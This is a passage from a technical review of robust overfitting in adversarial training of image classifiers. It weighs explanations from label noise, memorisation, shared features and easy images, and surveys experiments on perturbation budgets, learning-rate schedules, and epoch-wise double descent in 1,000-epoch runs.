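Several experiments support the memorisation step. Wang and colleagues collected altered training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested them again after epoch 150. The network then classified most of them correctly if the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it had not. They also relabelled misclassified training images with the network's wrong answers and continued ordinary training on those alone. Accuracy on clean test images exceeded 55%, compared with about 10% when the labels were random, so the altered images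 must have contained real features of the wrong classes.

The explanation also implies that a network that often mistakes attacked training cats for dogs before the learning-rate cut should mistake more attacked test dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation grew after the cut and was almost absent in a run without one. They also tabulated how often the network mistook each class for each other class, and a measure of the table's asymmetry fell from at least 350 before epoch 100 to at most 150 after epoch 200. However, label noise would produce much the same reversal, since it too involves a network learning to label dog-like pictures as cats. The two explanations differ mainly in that the game limits what the network can memorise.

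Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the non-robust features directly. Starting from a checkpoint at epoch 100, they added perturbations of up to 4/255 that made the training images easier for the network, then continued adversarial training for ten epochs. Robust test accuracy fell more with stronger perturbations, but it fell much less when the learning rate was not cut. To check that the drop did not come merely from altering the images, they compared these runs with runs on images altered by random noise of the same size.

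There is less evidence at large budgets. The two conditions imply that the decline should grow and then shrink as the budget increases, but they don't determine where it should peak, and the value of about 10/255 comes only from the sweep. Raising the budget partway through training nearly eliminated the gap, which supports the idea that a stronger attack can limit memorisation, although the test budget stayed fixed.

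In the fixed-set experiment of Dong, Liu and Shang, the network overfitted to adversarial images that never changed, at a learning rate that never dropped. Overfitting therefore requires neither a responsive attack nor a sudden shift in the balance. Memorisation may still be the cause, since unchanging images are presumably the easiest to memorise.

### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues hypothesize that a network becomes easier to attack when it stops using cross-class features, which are features found in more than one class. Wheels, for example, help to separate cars and trucks from frogs but not from each other. Under this hypothesis, the network learns cross-class features early in training but later stops using them, because they also raise its score for the wrong class and so keep the training loss from falling further. It then relies on features found in only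 one class.

They use a model with three classes to show how the budget could matter. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature that is present has a value drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and an absent feature is zero. The classifier gives weight $w_1$ to a class's own feature and weight $w_2$ to each of its two shared features.

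The attack can lower every feature that is present by $\epsilon$ and raise every absent one by $\epsilon$. This reduces the average advantage of a feature from $\mu$ to $\mu-2\epsilon$. Shared features have a further handicap. Each rival class lacks one of the image's two shared features, and the loss compares the correct class with its strongest rival, which is the one lacking the weaker feature. The smaller of two random draws is on average $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ below the mean. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, training therefore gives

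$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\epsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\mu-2\epsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right)$$

The weight on a shared feature reaches zero at the threshold $\epsilon_0=\tfrac12(\mu-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi})$, while the weight on a class's own feature stays positive for every budget below $\mu/2$. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, a shared feature gets 65% of the weight of a class's own feature at a budget of 0.1, about 30% at 0.3, and none above the threshold of about 0.36.

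A second theorem shows that the features discarded by training against a strong attack would have helped. For any budget below $\mu/2$, raising $w_2$ from zero towards $w_1$ always increases the chance that an attacked image scores higher for its own class than for a given rival class.

The theorems give the weights at the end of training for each budget, but they don't describe overfitting itself. Their model minimises the average loss over all possible images, so it has no separate training and test sets, and it has no epochs. The claim that a network first learns shared features and then drops them is based on measurements of real networks.

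For those measurements, Wei and colleagues recorded how much each internal feature contributed to the network's score for the correct class on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions within each class and calculated how similar the averages were for every pair of classes. They then added up the positive similarities to get one score, which is higher when classes rely on the same features. At a budget of 2/255, this score barely differed between the best and final checkpoints, and the difference grew with the budget up to 8/255. The table gives their scores for larger budgets, with the two drops calculated from their figures.

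| Training budget | Score at epoch 10 | Score at best checkpoint | Score at end | Drop in score | Drop in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 3.2 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that at very large budgets the network never learns many shared features, so it has fewer to lose. The scores do fall in the order this explanation predicts. But between 8/255 and 12/255 the drop in score shrinks by 39% and the drop in accuracy by only 13%, while between 12/255 and 16/255 they shrink by 11% and 30%. If losing shared features were the main cause of the decline, the two drops should shrink by more similar percentages.

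The theory also has to explain two opposite effects. Up to 8/255, a larger budget is supposed to worsen overfitting by making the network stop using shared features. Above 8/255, it is supposed to reduce overfitting by keeping the network from learning those features in the first place. Both could be true, but the theorem doesn't distinguish early from late training, so it can't be used to predict the budget at which one effect overtakes the other.

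Ordinary training also poses a difficulty for the three-class model. In the model, shared features get the most weight when there is no attack, but Wei and colleagues measured much lower scores in ordinary training than in adversarial training. The comparison is loose, because they scored the ordinary networks on clean images and the model leaves out non-robust features, which ordinary networks use heavily.

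Softer labels should also help if the shared-features explanation is right. In the three-class model, spreading some of the label's weight over the other classes raises the threshold at which shared features disappear. Wei and colleagues also found little difference in score between the best and final checkpoints when a network trained on another network's predictions. The success of the corrected labels at 8/255 therefore doesn't distinguish between the label-noise and shared-features explanations.

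### Easy images and added perturbations

Yu, Han and colleagues looked at how the loss was distributed across the training images. At small budgets, where they saw no decline, nearly all the images had a small loss. At large budgets, some images had a small loss and others a large one. This suggested that the decline at 8/255 might come from either the hard images, which are absent at small budgets, or the easy ones, which seem out of place under a strong attack.

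Robust test accuracy still fell substantially when the model trained without the hard images, but not when it trained without the easy ones. Most of the drop came from images whose loss became small only after the learning-rate cut at epoch 100.

Easy images make up almost the whole training set at small budgets, so they can't be harmful in themselves. Yu, Han and colleagues therefore blame images that are too easy for the strength of the attack. This explanation fits the facts, but it can't be used to predict how easy an image must be to cause harm at a given budget. The removal also worked batch by batch, so an image stopped contributing as soon as its loss fell below the chosen level. This prevents the network from fitting any image closely, so the result may simply be another sign that memorisation causes the decline.

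Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, tested the effect of easy images separately from that of the perturbations on them. From epoch 100, they treated any CIFAR-10 image with an adversarial loss below 1.7 as easy. The decline in robust accuracy was much smaller when they dropped these images from training, but it remained severe when they kept the images and stopped perturbing them.

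This appears to contradict the label-noise account. Unaltered images have correct labels, yet training on the easy images without perturbations did nothing to prevent the decline. The hard images, whose labels are presumably the least certain, caused little decline on their own. However, the loss threshold also stopped the network from fitting the hard images closely, so it could not memorise wrong labels on them.

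Yu, Shi and colleagues then tried to produce the decline artificially. Between epochs 50 and 100, before the decline normally begins, they perturbed each training image in the opposite direction to an attack before applying the usual attack. They left the test images unchanged. Robust test accuracy deteriorated when this extra perturbation had a budget of 2, 4, 6 or 8/255. When they instead raised the extra budget steadily over the 50 epochs, the learning curve resembled robust overfitting.

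The experiment shows that a growing, network-dependent change to the training images is enough to produce such a curve. It resembles the experiment in which Wang and colleagues added perturbations that made training images easier. But the extra budget is separate from the attack's budget, so the result doesn't show what happens when the attack gets stronger. It also doesn't show that test accuracy declines for the same reason in ordinary adversarial training, since many ways of making training images less like test images would lower it.

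Yu, Shi and colleagues propose a feedback loop. The network is more robust on some training images than on test images, so attacks on the two sets alter different features. Training on the altered images makes the learned features less useful for test images, which widens the difference in robustness. At small budgets the perturbations are too weak to do much damage. At very large budgets the network can't become very robust even on its training images, so the difference narrows and the loop weakens.

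A difference in robustness between the two sets is not enough to start the loop. The ResNet-18 runs in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* already had a large robust generalization gap at 2/255, where the decline is slight or absent. The account can explain this only if the size of the perturbation also matters, and it includes no estimate of how much each factor contributes.

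### How large a budget can be before fitting does harm

Overfitting is called benign when a network fits all its training data, including any mislabelled examples, and still performs about as well as possible on new data. Theorems showing benign overfitting in adversarial training hold only when the perturbation budget is small compared with whatever distinguishes the classes.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) studies two-layer networks trained on two-class data. The classes are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with random variation around each centre, and a small share of the labels are wrong. The theorem requires an ℓ2 budget no larger than $\|\mu\|$, which is half the distance between the centres. Under its conditions, adversarial training reduces the robust training loss to zero, while clean test error stays close to the share of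 wrong labels. Robust test error also comes close to that share if the budget is small enough.

The limit of exactly $\|\mu\|$ depends on a technical change to training, which skips the attack on the first step. With an attack on that step too, the budget has to be smaller than $\|\mu\|$ by some fixed factor.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, April 2026) proves a similar result for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to decide how much weight each patch gets. In the paper's simplified version, one patch carries a signal $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$ that identifies the class, and the others contain only noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$. The two signals have the same length $\|\mu\|$ and are at right angles. The attack can move every patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to $\tau$.

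Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ranges of budget:

- When $\tau$ is at most about $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the size of the attention layer, training proceeds much as it would without an attack, and attention learns to favour the signal.
- Between that level and a constant multiple of $\|\mu\|$, the perturbations cancel what attention would have learned. It weights all patches almost equally, and the transformer behaves like a linear classifier. It can still fit the training data harmlessly, but it needs a stronger signal or more images.
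- At larger budgets, error on new data becomes substantial and the overfitting is no longer benign.

In the first two ranges, the robust training loss falls to any chosen small target, and the robust test error satisfies a bound that simplifies to

$$\text{robust test error}\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2}{\sigma_p^2}\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant. The bound depends on how much signal is left after the attack, compared with the noise. Suppose $C\|\mu\|^2/\sigma_p^2=20$. With a budget of a quarter of $\|\mu\|$, the bound on robust test error is about 0.001%. At half of $\|\mu\|$ it is 0.7%, and at 0.7 of $\|\mu\|$ it is 17%. The budget can't go much higher than that, whatever the noise. The two signals are $\sqrt{2}\,\|\mu\|$ apart, so at about 0.71 of $\|\mu\|$ an attack can move either one to the midpoint, where no classifier can tell them apart.

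These theorems don't cover image sets like CIFAR-10, because both require the number of values per input to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10 that square is 2.5 billion, and an image has only 3,072 values. Zhang and colleagues still report that experiments on CIFAR-10 and other image sets agree with their conditions.

*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a condition that researchers can check on real images. Two classes are separated at budget $\epsilon$ if every image in one is at least $2\epsilon$ from every image in the other, so that attacks cannot make images from different classes identical. The paper cites an earlier measurement that puts the limit for CIFAR-10 at 0.212 under ℓ∞, or about 54/255. The usual budget of 8/255 is nearly seven times smaller.

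Shi and colleagues prove that if the classes are separated, the labels are reliable and the budget is small, infinitely many networks can fit the adversarial training data almost perfectly and still have low robust test error. If the true relationship between images and labels is smooth enough, the number of weights only has to grow in proportion to the number of training images. Even these networks do worse on attacked images than on clean ones.

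The proof constructs such networks but does not show that training finds them, and results on CIFAR-10 suggest that it often doesn't. Robust accuracy declines at 8/255 even though the classes are well separated. They are still separated at 32/255, where Dong, Xu and colleagues could not get PGD training to fit even the training images fully. Because 2/255 and 8/255 are both far below the limit, separation can't explain why the decline appears somewhere between them.

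All three sets of theorems are consistent with the finding that fitting does little harm at small budgets. However, they concern the error a network can reach and do not cover accuracy rising to a peak and then falling. They give no guarantee for budgets above their limits, but the lack of a guarantee is no reason to expect a smaller decline there.

### Prediction and hindsight

None of these accounts predicted the inverted U before researchers had seen it. The label noise explanation, proposed in 2021, implies only that robust overfitting rises with the budget. Wang and colleagues present the inverted U as a surprising finding and then explain it. Their explanation needs no extra premise, because if robust overfitting requires both a strong attack and successful memorisation, it should be small at either extreme of the budget. Later researchers adapted their accounts to the known curve.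 Wei and colleagues add that large budgets prevent early learning of shared features, and Yu, Shi and colleagues add that large budgets limit robustness on the training images.

The small-budget result was also known before it was explained. Dong, Liu and Shang cite the earlier finding of Dong, Xu and colleagues that the decline vanishes at small budgets, and propose label noise as the reason. Yu, Han and colleagues started with the difference between small and large budgets and looked for its cause.

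The decline in robust accuracy shrinks in percentage points at large budgets, which label noise alone does not explain. As a share of the best robust accuracy, however, the decline barely changes between 8/255 and 16/255, which leaves little to explain. The strength of the evidence against label noise therefore depends on how the decline is measured. A better test would match the test budget to the training budget and continue the sweep up to 32/255. By then the network can no longer fit its training images fully, so the share of accuracy lost should clearly fall if memorisation is the cause.

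## Training length and the learning-rate schedule

In many of the CIFAR-10 runs described so far, robust test accuracy peaked soon after the first learning-rate cut and then fell. The cut is an obvious possible cause, but the decline might instead depend only on training length, because the cut usually comes halfway through training, at about epoch 100. To separate these explanations, researchers have moved the cut, changed its size and left it out.

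### Two ways to train for longer

"Training longer" can mean continuing a run past its best checkpoint, or choosing a longer schedule from the start and delaying the learning-rate cuts in proportion. A 400-epoch run, for example, would have its cuts at epochs 200 and 300 instead of 100 and 150. Only the first kind of comparison measures robust overfitting, which is a fall in robust test accuracy within a single run.

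A longer schedule can end with higher robust accuracy than a shorter one and still lose more accuracy after its peak. Suppose a 100-epoch schedule peaks at 50% robust accuracy and ends at 46%, while a 200-epoch schedule peaks at 53% and ends at 48%. The longer schedule ends 2 points higher, but its best-to-final gap is 5 points instead of 4.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared four schedule lengths for a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Every schedule divided the learning rate by 10 halfway through training and again at the three-quarter point. The robust accuracies below were measured against a mixture of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, another strong attack.

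| Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.83 | 47.25 |
| 100 | 84.30 | 49.89 |
| 200 | 84.85 | 50.80 |
| 400 | 83.11 | 50.16 |

The 400-epoch schedule scores 0.64 points below the 200-epoch one. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, so the difference reflects a slightly lower peak for the longer schedule, not a best-to-final gap. The difference is small but probably real. The 200-epoch score of 50.80 is the average of ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The other rows each report the better of two runs, which should raise their scores slightly.

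The improvement from 50 to 200 epochs compares only the best checkpoints, so it doesn't show that accuracy kept rising within each run. The learning curves of Gowal and colleagues show robust overfitting when training goes on for longer. Their 200-epoch networks peaked about five-sixths of the way through, shortly after the second learning-rate cut. The CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues peaked shortly after the first cut.

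*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) also found that extra epochs did not improve the existing methods in its comparison, and that one of them, REAT, got worse. The paper uses datasets where some classes have far more images than others.

### Smoother schedules

If a sudden drop in the learning rate triggers the decline in robust test accuracy, a gradual one might avoid it. Rice and colleagues tried five schedules on CIFAR-10, using a pre-activation ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

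| Schedule | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 100 and 0.001 from epoch 150 | 200 |
| Multiple-step | 0.1, reduced by 0.01 every 50 epochs until it reaches 0.01 | 500 |
| Linear | 0.1 for 100 epochs, a steady fall to 0.01 over the next 50, then 0.01 | 200 |
| Cyclic | Rises from 0 to 0.2 by epoch 80, then falls back to 0 | 200 |
| Cosine | Falls from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve | 200 |

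Robust overfitting occurred under all five learning-rate schedules. The smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but their best checkpoints all had higher robust test error than the piecewise schedule's best, which was 46.7%. A sudden cut in the learning rate brings a sharp improvement just before robust performance declines, and gradual schedules reduce that improvement.

The cyclic schedule is a partial exception because its best checkpoint comes near the end of the run, which leaves little time for accuracy to fall. Rice and colleagues still count it as robust overfitting, which they believe stopped the network from improving further. When they stretched the cycle to 300 epochs, the learning curve had a similar shape, but the best and final checkpoints were both worse.

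Gowal and colleagues also found that the best checkpoint was less robust under gradual schedules. Their WRN-28-10 reached 47.49% robust accuracy with a cosine schedule and 47.73% when the learning rate dropped a little every five epochs, compared with 50.80% when it was cut sharply twice.

Wang and colleagues repeated the cosine and linear schedules and saw severe overfitting after epoch 130. In another experiment, they kept the learning rate at 0.1 until epoch 100, then lowered it gradually to 0.01 by epoch 150 and 0.001 by epoch 200. When they tested a running average of the network's weights under AutoAttack, accuracy fell from 50.59% to 44.08% with the cosine version, from 50.67% to 44.63% with the linear version, and from 49.89% to 43.83% with sudden cuts.

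The gap is therefore at least 6 points whether the learning rate falls suddenly or gradually. The peaks are slightly higher with the gradual schedules, which is the opposite of what Rice and colleagues found. Weight averaging may be the reason. At a high learning rate the weights jump around between updates, and a sudden cut lets them settle. Averaging smooths out the same jumps, so a sudden cut helps less when the weights are averaged.

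*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports a similar failure for a one-cycle schedule, in which the learning rate rises once and then falls. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss on attacked test images fell and then rose. The overfitting disappeared when the schedule was combined with a rescaled square loss, which penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs and their targets.

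### Short runs with no visible decline

Rice and colleagues found two setups in which robust accuracy had not fallen by the end of training. In one, they trained with single-step FGSM from a random start for 50 epochs, on a cyclic schedule with a maximum learning rate of 0.2. The final robust test error was 53.22%, about the same as the 53.7% at the best checkpoint of their 200-epoch FGSM run. They had to choose the number of epochs carefully, because too few left the network less robust and too many brought back the decline in robust accuracy.

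The second setup was a pre-activation ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on the method's default schedule of 100 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90. Avoiding a visible decline in robust accuracy took both the smaller network and the shorter schedule, since a Wide ResNet declined on the same schedule and the ResNet-18 declined on the usual 200-epoch one. Rice and colleagues suggest that the short schedule amounts to early stopping. The public TRADES code stops even sooner, at epoch 76, one epoch after the first cut. When Rice and colleagues reproduced the original experiment, the checkpoint just after that cut was the best of all 100 epochs.

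*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) builds early stopping into the schedule by halving the learning rate every epoch after the 75th. Ten halvings reduce it about 1,000-fold, so the weights soon barely change. The paper reports that this prevents overfitting, and attributes the effect to passing as quickly as possible through the stage of training at a small learning rate. A large reduction in the learning rate is evidently harmless if the network spends only a few epochs at rates that are small but still high enough to change its weights.

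### Moving, shrinking and removing the cut

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether cutting the learning rate causes robust test accuracy to decline. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for up to 1,000 epochs. When they kept the learning rate at 0.1 throughout, robust test accuracy had not declined by the end. When they cut the learning rate, accuracy began to decline immediately, at whichever epoch they did so.

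This is good evidence that the learning-rate cut triggers the decline in that setup. If the decline came after about 100 epochs regardless of the schedule, moving the cut would not have changed when it began.

Rice and colleagues also varied when the learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01, testing epochs 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. Robust overfitting occurred each time, and the lowest robust test error stayed between 46.7% and 47.4%. The timing of the drop therefore determined when robust performance began to decline but had little effect on the best checkpoint's robust test error.

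The size of the learning-rate cut matters more. Wang and colleagues divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20, and the decline in robust accuracy grew steadily with the factor. They give exact figures for four factors, again measured under AutoAttack on a running average of the weights.

| Learning rate divided by | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Final clean accuracy (%) |
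|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50.80 | 50.75 | 0.05 | 81.27 |
| 1.5 | 50.81 | 50.58 | 0.23 | 82.39 |
| 4 | 50.38 | 46.95 | 3.43 | 85.38 |
| 10 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 6.06 | 84.94 |

Dividing the learning rate by 1.5 instead of the usual 10 nearly removes the gap and raises final robust accuracy by almost 7 points, but lowers clean accuracy by about 2.5 points. The best checkpoint is also slightly better with the smaller cut.

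That last benefit probably depends on weight averaging. Rice and colleagues found that, without it, smaller learning-rate cuts gave worse best checkpoints. The lowest robust test error was 49.3% after a cut from 0.1 to 0.05, 46.7% after a cut to 0.01, and 46.0% after a cut to 0.006. For an ordinary network, then, avoiding the cut also means giving up the improvement that comes just before the decline, whereas early stopping keeps it.

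### Declines that begin without a cut

Robust accuracy can fall even while the learning rate is constant, as Rice and colleagues found on SVHN. Under ℓ2 attacks, robust test error started rising after the ninth epoch, long before the first scheduled learning-rate cut. It also rose before any cut under ℓ∞ attacks.

The SVHN runs started at a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after the first cut. One hypothesis is that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it. If so, having a low learning rate matters more than lowering it during training. One of the ImageNet models is consistent with this, since it got gradually worse at a constant rate of 0.001.

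Robustness also declined with a low constant learning rate in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which proposes a single-step training method. A WRN-28-10 trained for 200 epochs at a rate of 0.001, apparently without decay, lost a little robustness but showed no catastrophic overfitting. The paper used the Adam optimizer, which rescales the update for each weight, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

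The threshold idea is harder to reconcile with a result from Dong, Liu and Shang. They found robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate of 0.1, the rate at which Wang and colleagues found none.

| Study | Data and network | Constant learning rate | Epochs at that rate | Weight decay | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, pre-activation ResNet-18 | 0.1 | Up to 1,000 | 0.0005 | No |
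| Dong, Liu and Shang | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-5 | 0.1 | 1,000 | None | Yes |
| Rice and colleagues | SVHN, pre-activation ResNet-18 | 0.01 | First 100 | 0.0005 | Yes |

The two CIFAR-10 experiments both use a budget of 8/255, ten PGD steps of 2/255 and batches of 128 images, and their maximum training lengths are about the same. The difference in network is unlikely to explain the conflict. The networks are similar in size, with about 9.1 million weights in the WRN-28-5 and 11.2 million in the ResNet-18, and Dong, Liu and Shang saw a similar curve when they trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 themselves.

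The most obvious remaining difference is that Wang and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, and Dong, Liu and Shang did not. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that networks with less weight decay train faster and tend to overfit more. For a WRN-34-10 with weight decay of 0.0001 or 0.0002, the paper moved the first learning-rate cut from epoch 100 to epoch 40, just before overfitting would have started. Those networks would apparently have begun to overfit even without a cut.

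A plausible reason weight decay matters this much is that both networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range. Doubling all the weights in such a layer leaves the network's predictions unchanged but halves the gradient. Each update is then half as large and is applied to weights twice as large, so its relative effect is a quarter of what it was. Without weight decay these weights tend to grow during training, so the effective learning rate falls even if the schedule holds it constant. This may have happened in the run of Dong, Liu and Shang.

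This would reconcile the two results and preserve the threshold idea, but it is a conjecture. Repeating Wang and colleagues' constant-rate run without weight decay, and with everything else unchanged, could test it.

However, Gowal and colleagues found that switching off weight decay lowered robust accuracy by 5.06 points in a WRN-28-10 trained on the usual schedule, even at the best checkpoint.

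### Why the cut matters

Robust overfitting can occur without a scheduled learning-rate cut, as the SVHN runs show, and a cut does not always cause it. Dividing the learning rate by 1.3 produced almost no decline in robust test performance, and halving it every epoch had the same result. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the usual two tenfold cuts lead to at most a slight decline.

A better explanation is the memorisation described earlier, in which a lower learning rate lets the network fit its attacked training images too closely. Wang and colleagues found that with ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy on those images rose sharply after the learning-rate cut, to over 80% by epoch 200. It reached only 65% with ReBAT, which also adds a term to the loss and shows almost no decline in robust test accuracy. Robust test accuracy peaked at about epoch 110 with ordinary adversarial training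 and at about epoch 170 with ReBAT.

In Wang and colleagues' constant-rate run, robust accuracy on the training images levelled off and stayed roughly constant for hundreds of epochs. This suggests that cutting the learning rate does more than help the network reach a close fit sooner. With the usual weight decay, a learning rate of 0.1 seems to limit how closely a network can fit attacked images, and the cut removes that limit. Without weight decay, the network can apparently pass the limit without a cut, in which case a cut would mainly save time.

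The experiments on schedules mostly plot robust test accuracy against epochs, which makes this explanation hard to check. Plotting accuracy against robust training loss would be more informative. If the close fit causes the decline, test accuracy should start to fall at about the same training loss under different schedules. If it starts to fall at very different losses, the learning rate must also affect test accuracy in some other way.

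### Long runs with little or no decline

Some methods keep large learning-rate cuts and still avoid most of the decline, which is further evidence that a cut does not make the decline inevitable. Dong, Liu and Shang extended training with their corrected labels to 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller images), and robust test accuracy held steady on all three.

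Wang and colleagues trained for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10 with ReBAT and CutMix, which pastes a patch from one training image into another. Final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.22% after 200 epochs to 51.32% after 500. With CutMix and weight averaging but without the rest of ReBAT, the extra 300 epochs added only 0.11 points. The ReBAT run divided the learning rate by 4, which had lowered accuracy by 3.43 points in the earlier experiment with weight averaging alone. ReBAT's extra loss term and CutMix must therefore have prevented much of this drop.

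Changing the attack's objective can also reduce robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes BETA-AT, a method in which the attack maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, while the network still minimises an ordinary training loss. After the learning rate was cut at epoch 100, robust accuracy declined with standard adversarial training but not with BETA-AT.

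*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested Muon, an optimizer that reshapes each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Muon improved robust accuracy more quickly in the early and middle stages of training, but several runs still overfitted late in training. The paper lists learning-rate decay, momentum and the limited number of training images among the likely contributors, and recommends choosing the checkpoint by its robust accuracy on validation images.

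## Very long training and the second fall in robust error

Most of the runs described so far lasted about 200 epochs, and when robust test error rose partway through, it was usually still high at the end. In some much longer runs, it later fell again. The same pattern occurs in ordinary training and is called epoch-wise double descent, in which a single network's test error falls, rises, and then falls again as training continues. Robust overfitting may be the middle part of such a curve, with training stopped before the second fall. Researchers disagree about this, and the answer affects whether training for longer is ever a sensible response to rising robust error.

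### Epoch-wise double descent in ordinary training

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 after giving 20% of the training images a random wrong label. They used Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0001 for up to 4,000 epochs. In large networks, test error fell, rose around the time the network came close to fitting every training label, and then fell again. Medium-sized networks only just fitted the labels by the end of training, and their test error fell and then rose. The smallest networks never fitted the labels, and their test error fell throughout.

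To explain this, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$, which is roughly the largest training set that the procedure can fit:

$$\mathrm{EMC}(T)=\max\big\{\,n:\;\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))\big]\le\eta\,\big\}$$

Here $S$ is a random set of $n$ labelled images, $\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))$ is the share of those images that the trained network gets wrong, and $\eta$ is a small tolerance, set to 0.1. The training procedure $T$ includes the network, the optimizer and the number of updates, so training for longer raises its complexity. The hypothesis is that extra complexity reduces test error when the EMC is well below or well above the size of the training set, but may increase it when the two are about equal.

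Suppose a network can fit 20,000 images after 10,000 updates, 50,000 after 40,000 updates and 80,000 after 120,000 updates. On a training set of 50,000 images, any peak in test error should come around 40,000 updates. The hypothesis is informal because Nakkiran and colleagues have no principled way to choose $\eta$ or calculate the width of the harmful range.

Wrong labels matter most near that point. A network that can only just fit the training set has essentially one way to do so, and fitting the wrong labels makes its other predictions worse. With more complexity, the network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training can find one that memorises the wrong labels with little damage to other predictions. The table gives Nakkiran and colleagues' results for three setups with data augmentation (random crops and flips).

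| Data and network | Second fall with correct labels | With 10% wrong labels | With 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5-layer convolutional network | No | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | No | Yes | Yes |

Their translation models, which they trained without adding wrong labels, showed no epoch-wise double descent either.

Later experiments fit this picture fairly well. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), convolutional networks trained with 20% wrong labels showed the second fall only above a certain width. Narrower networks did not bring down their training loss within 4,000 epochs. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that the effect needs a critical amount of noise, and that simple early-stopping rules fail only at intermediate noise levels. However, it also reports some tension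 between its results and the idea that effective complexity explains double descent in general.

### The disagreement about robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues argue that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena. Longer training and a wider network both make a model more complex, so if double descent explained robust overfitting, the two changes should have similar effects. In their experiments, longer training raised robust test error at every width they tried, whereas widening the network lowered it, apart from a rise at intermediate widths.

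Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) take the opposite view in *Double Descent in Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of their label-noise paper. They hold that robust overfitting is the early part of an epoch-wise double descent, and that the usual training schedules end before robust error falls a second time.

Even without evidence from longer training runs, the argument of Rice and colleagues has gaps. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the test error of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with correct labels showed double descent as width increased, but not over epochs. Their experiment with adversarial training varied only the width, so it doesn't settle what happens over epochs.

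A 200-epoch run may also end too early to show a second fall in robust error. In Wang and colleagues' run, robust accuracy on the training images was over 80% by epoch 200, which may still be short of the 90% that a tolerance of 0.1 requires. If the double-descent account is right, such a run would stop near the peak of robust test error.

### Runs of 1,000 epochs

Dong, Liu and Shang trained Wide ResNets of depth 28 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a budget of 8/255. They kept the learning rate fixed, used no weight decay and continued for 1,000 epochs, five times the usual length. Their default network was WRN-28-5. They also used width factors below 1, as low as one-eighth in one experiment, to get very small networks.

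Robust test error fell steadily in a small network, fell and then rose in a medium-sized one, and fell, rose and fell again in WRN-28-5. This pattern became more complete as the networks got wider, as Nakkiran and colleagues saw with wrong labels. Dong, Liu and Shang used 5,000 training images and Adam to save time in the comparison that covered the most widths. They present its results as smoothed curves without error figures, so the height of the peak and the depth of the second fall are hard to state.

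Robust error also fell a second time in a pre-activation ResNet-18 and in VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network without shortcut connections. The second fall came later in VGG-11 than in WRN-28-5, although the two networks have similar numbers of weights (9.2 million and 9.1 million). Dong, Liu and Shang attribute the delay to VGG-11's generally weaker performance.

The learning-rate schedule made a bigger difference.

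| Optimizer and learning rate | Second fall within 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| SGD, fixed at 0.1 | Yes |
| Adam, fixed at 0.0001 | Yes |
| SGD, rising from 0 to 0.2 by epoch 400, then falling to 0 | Yes |
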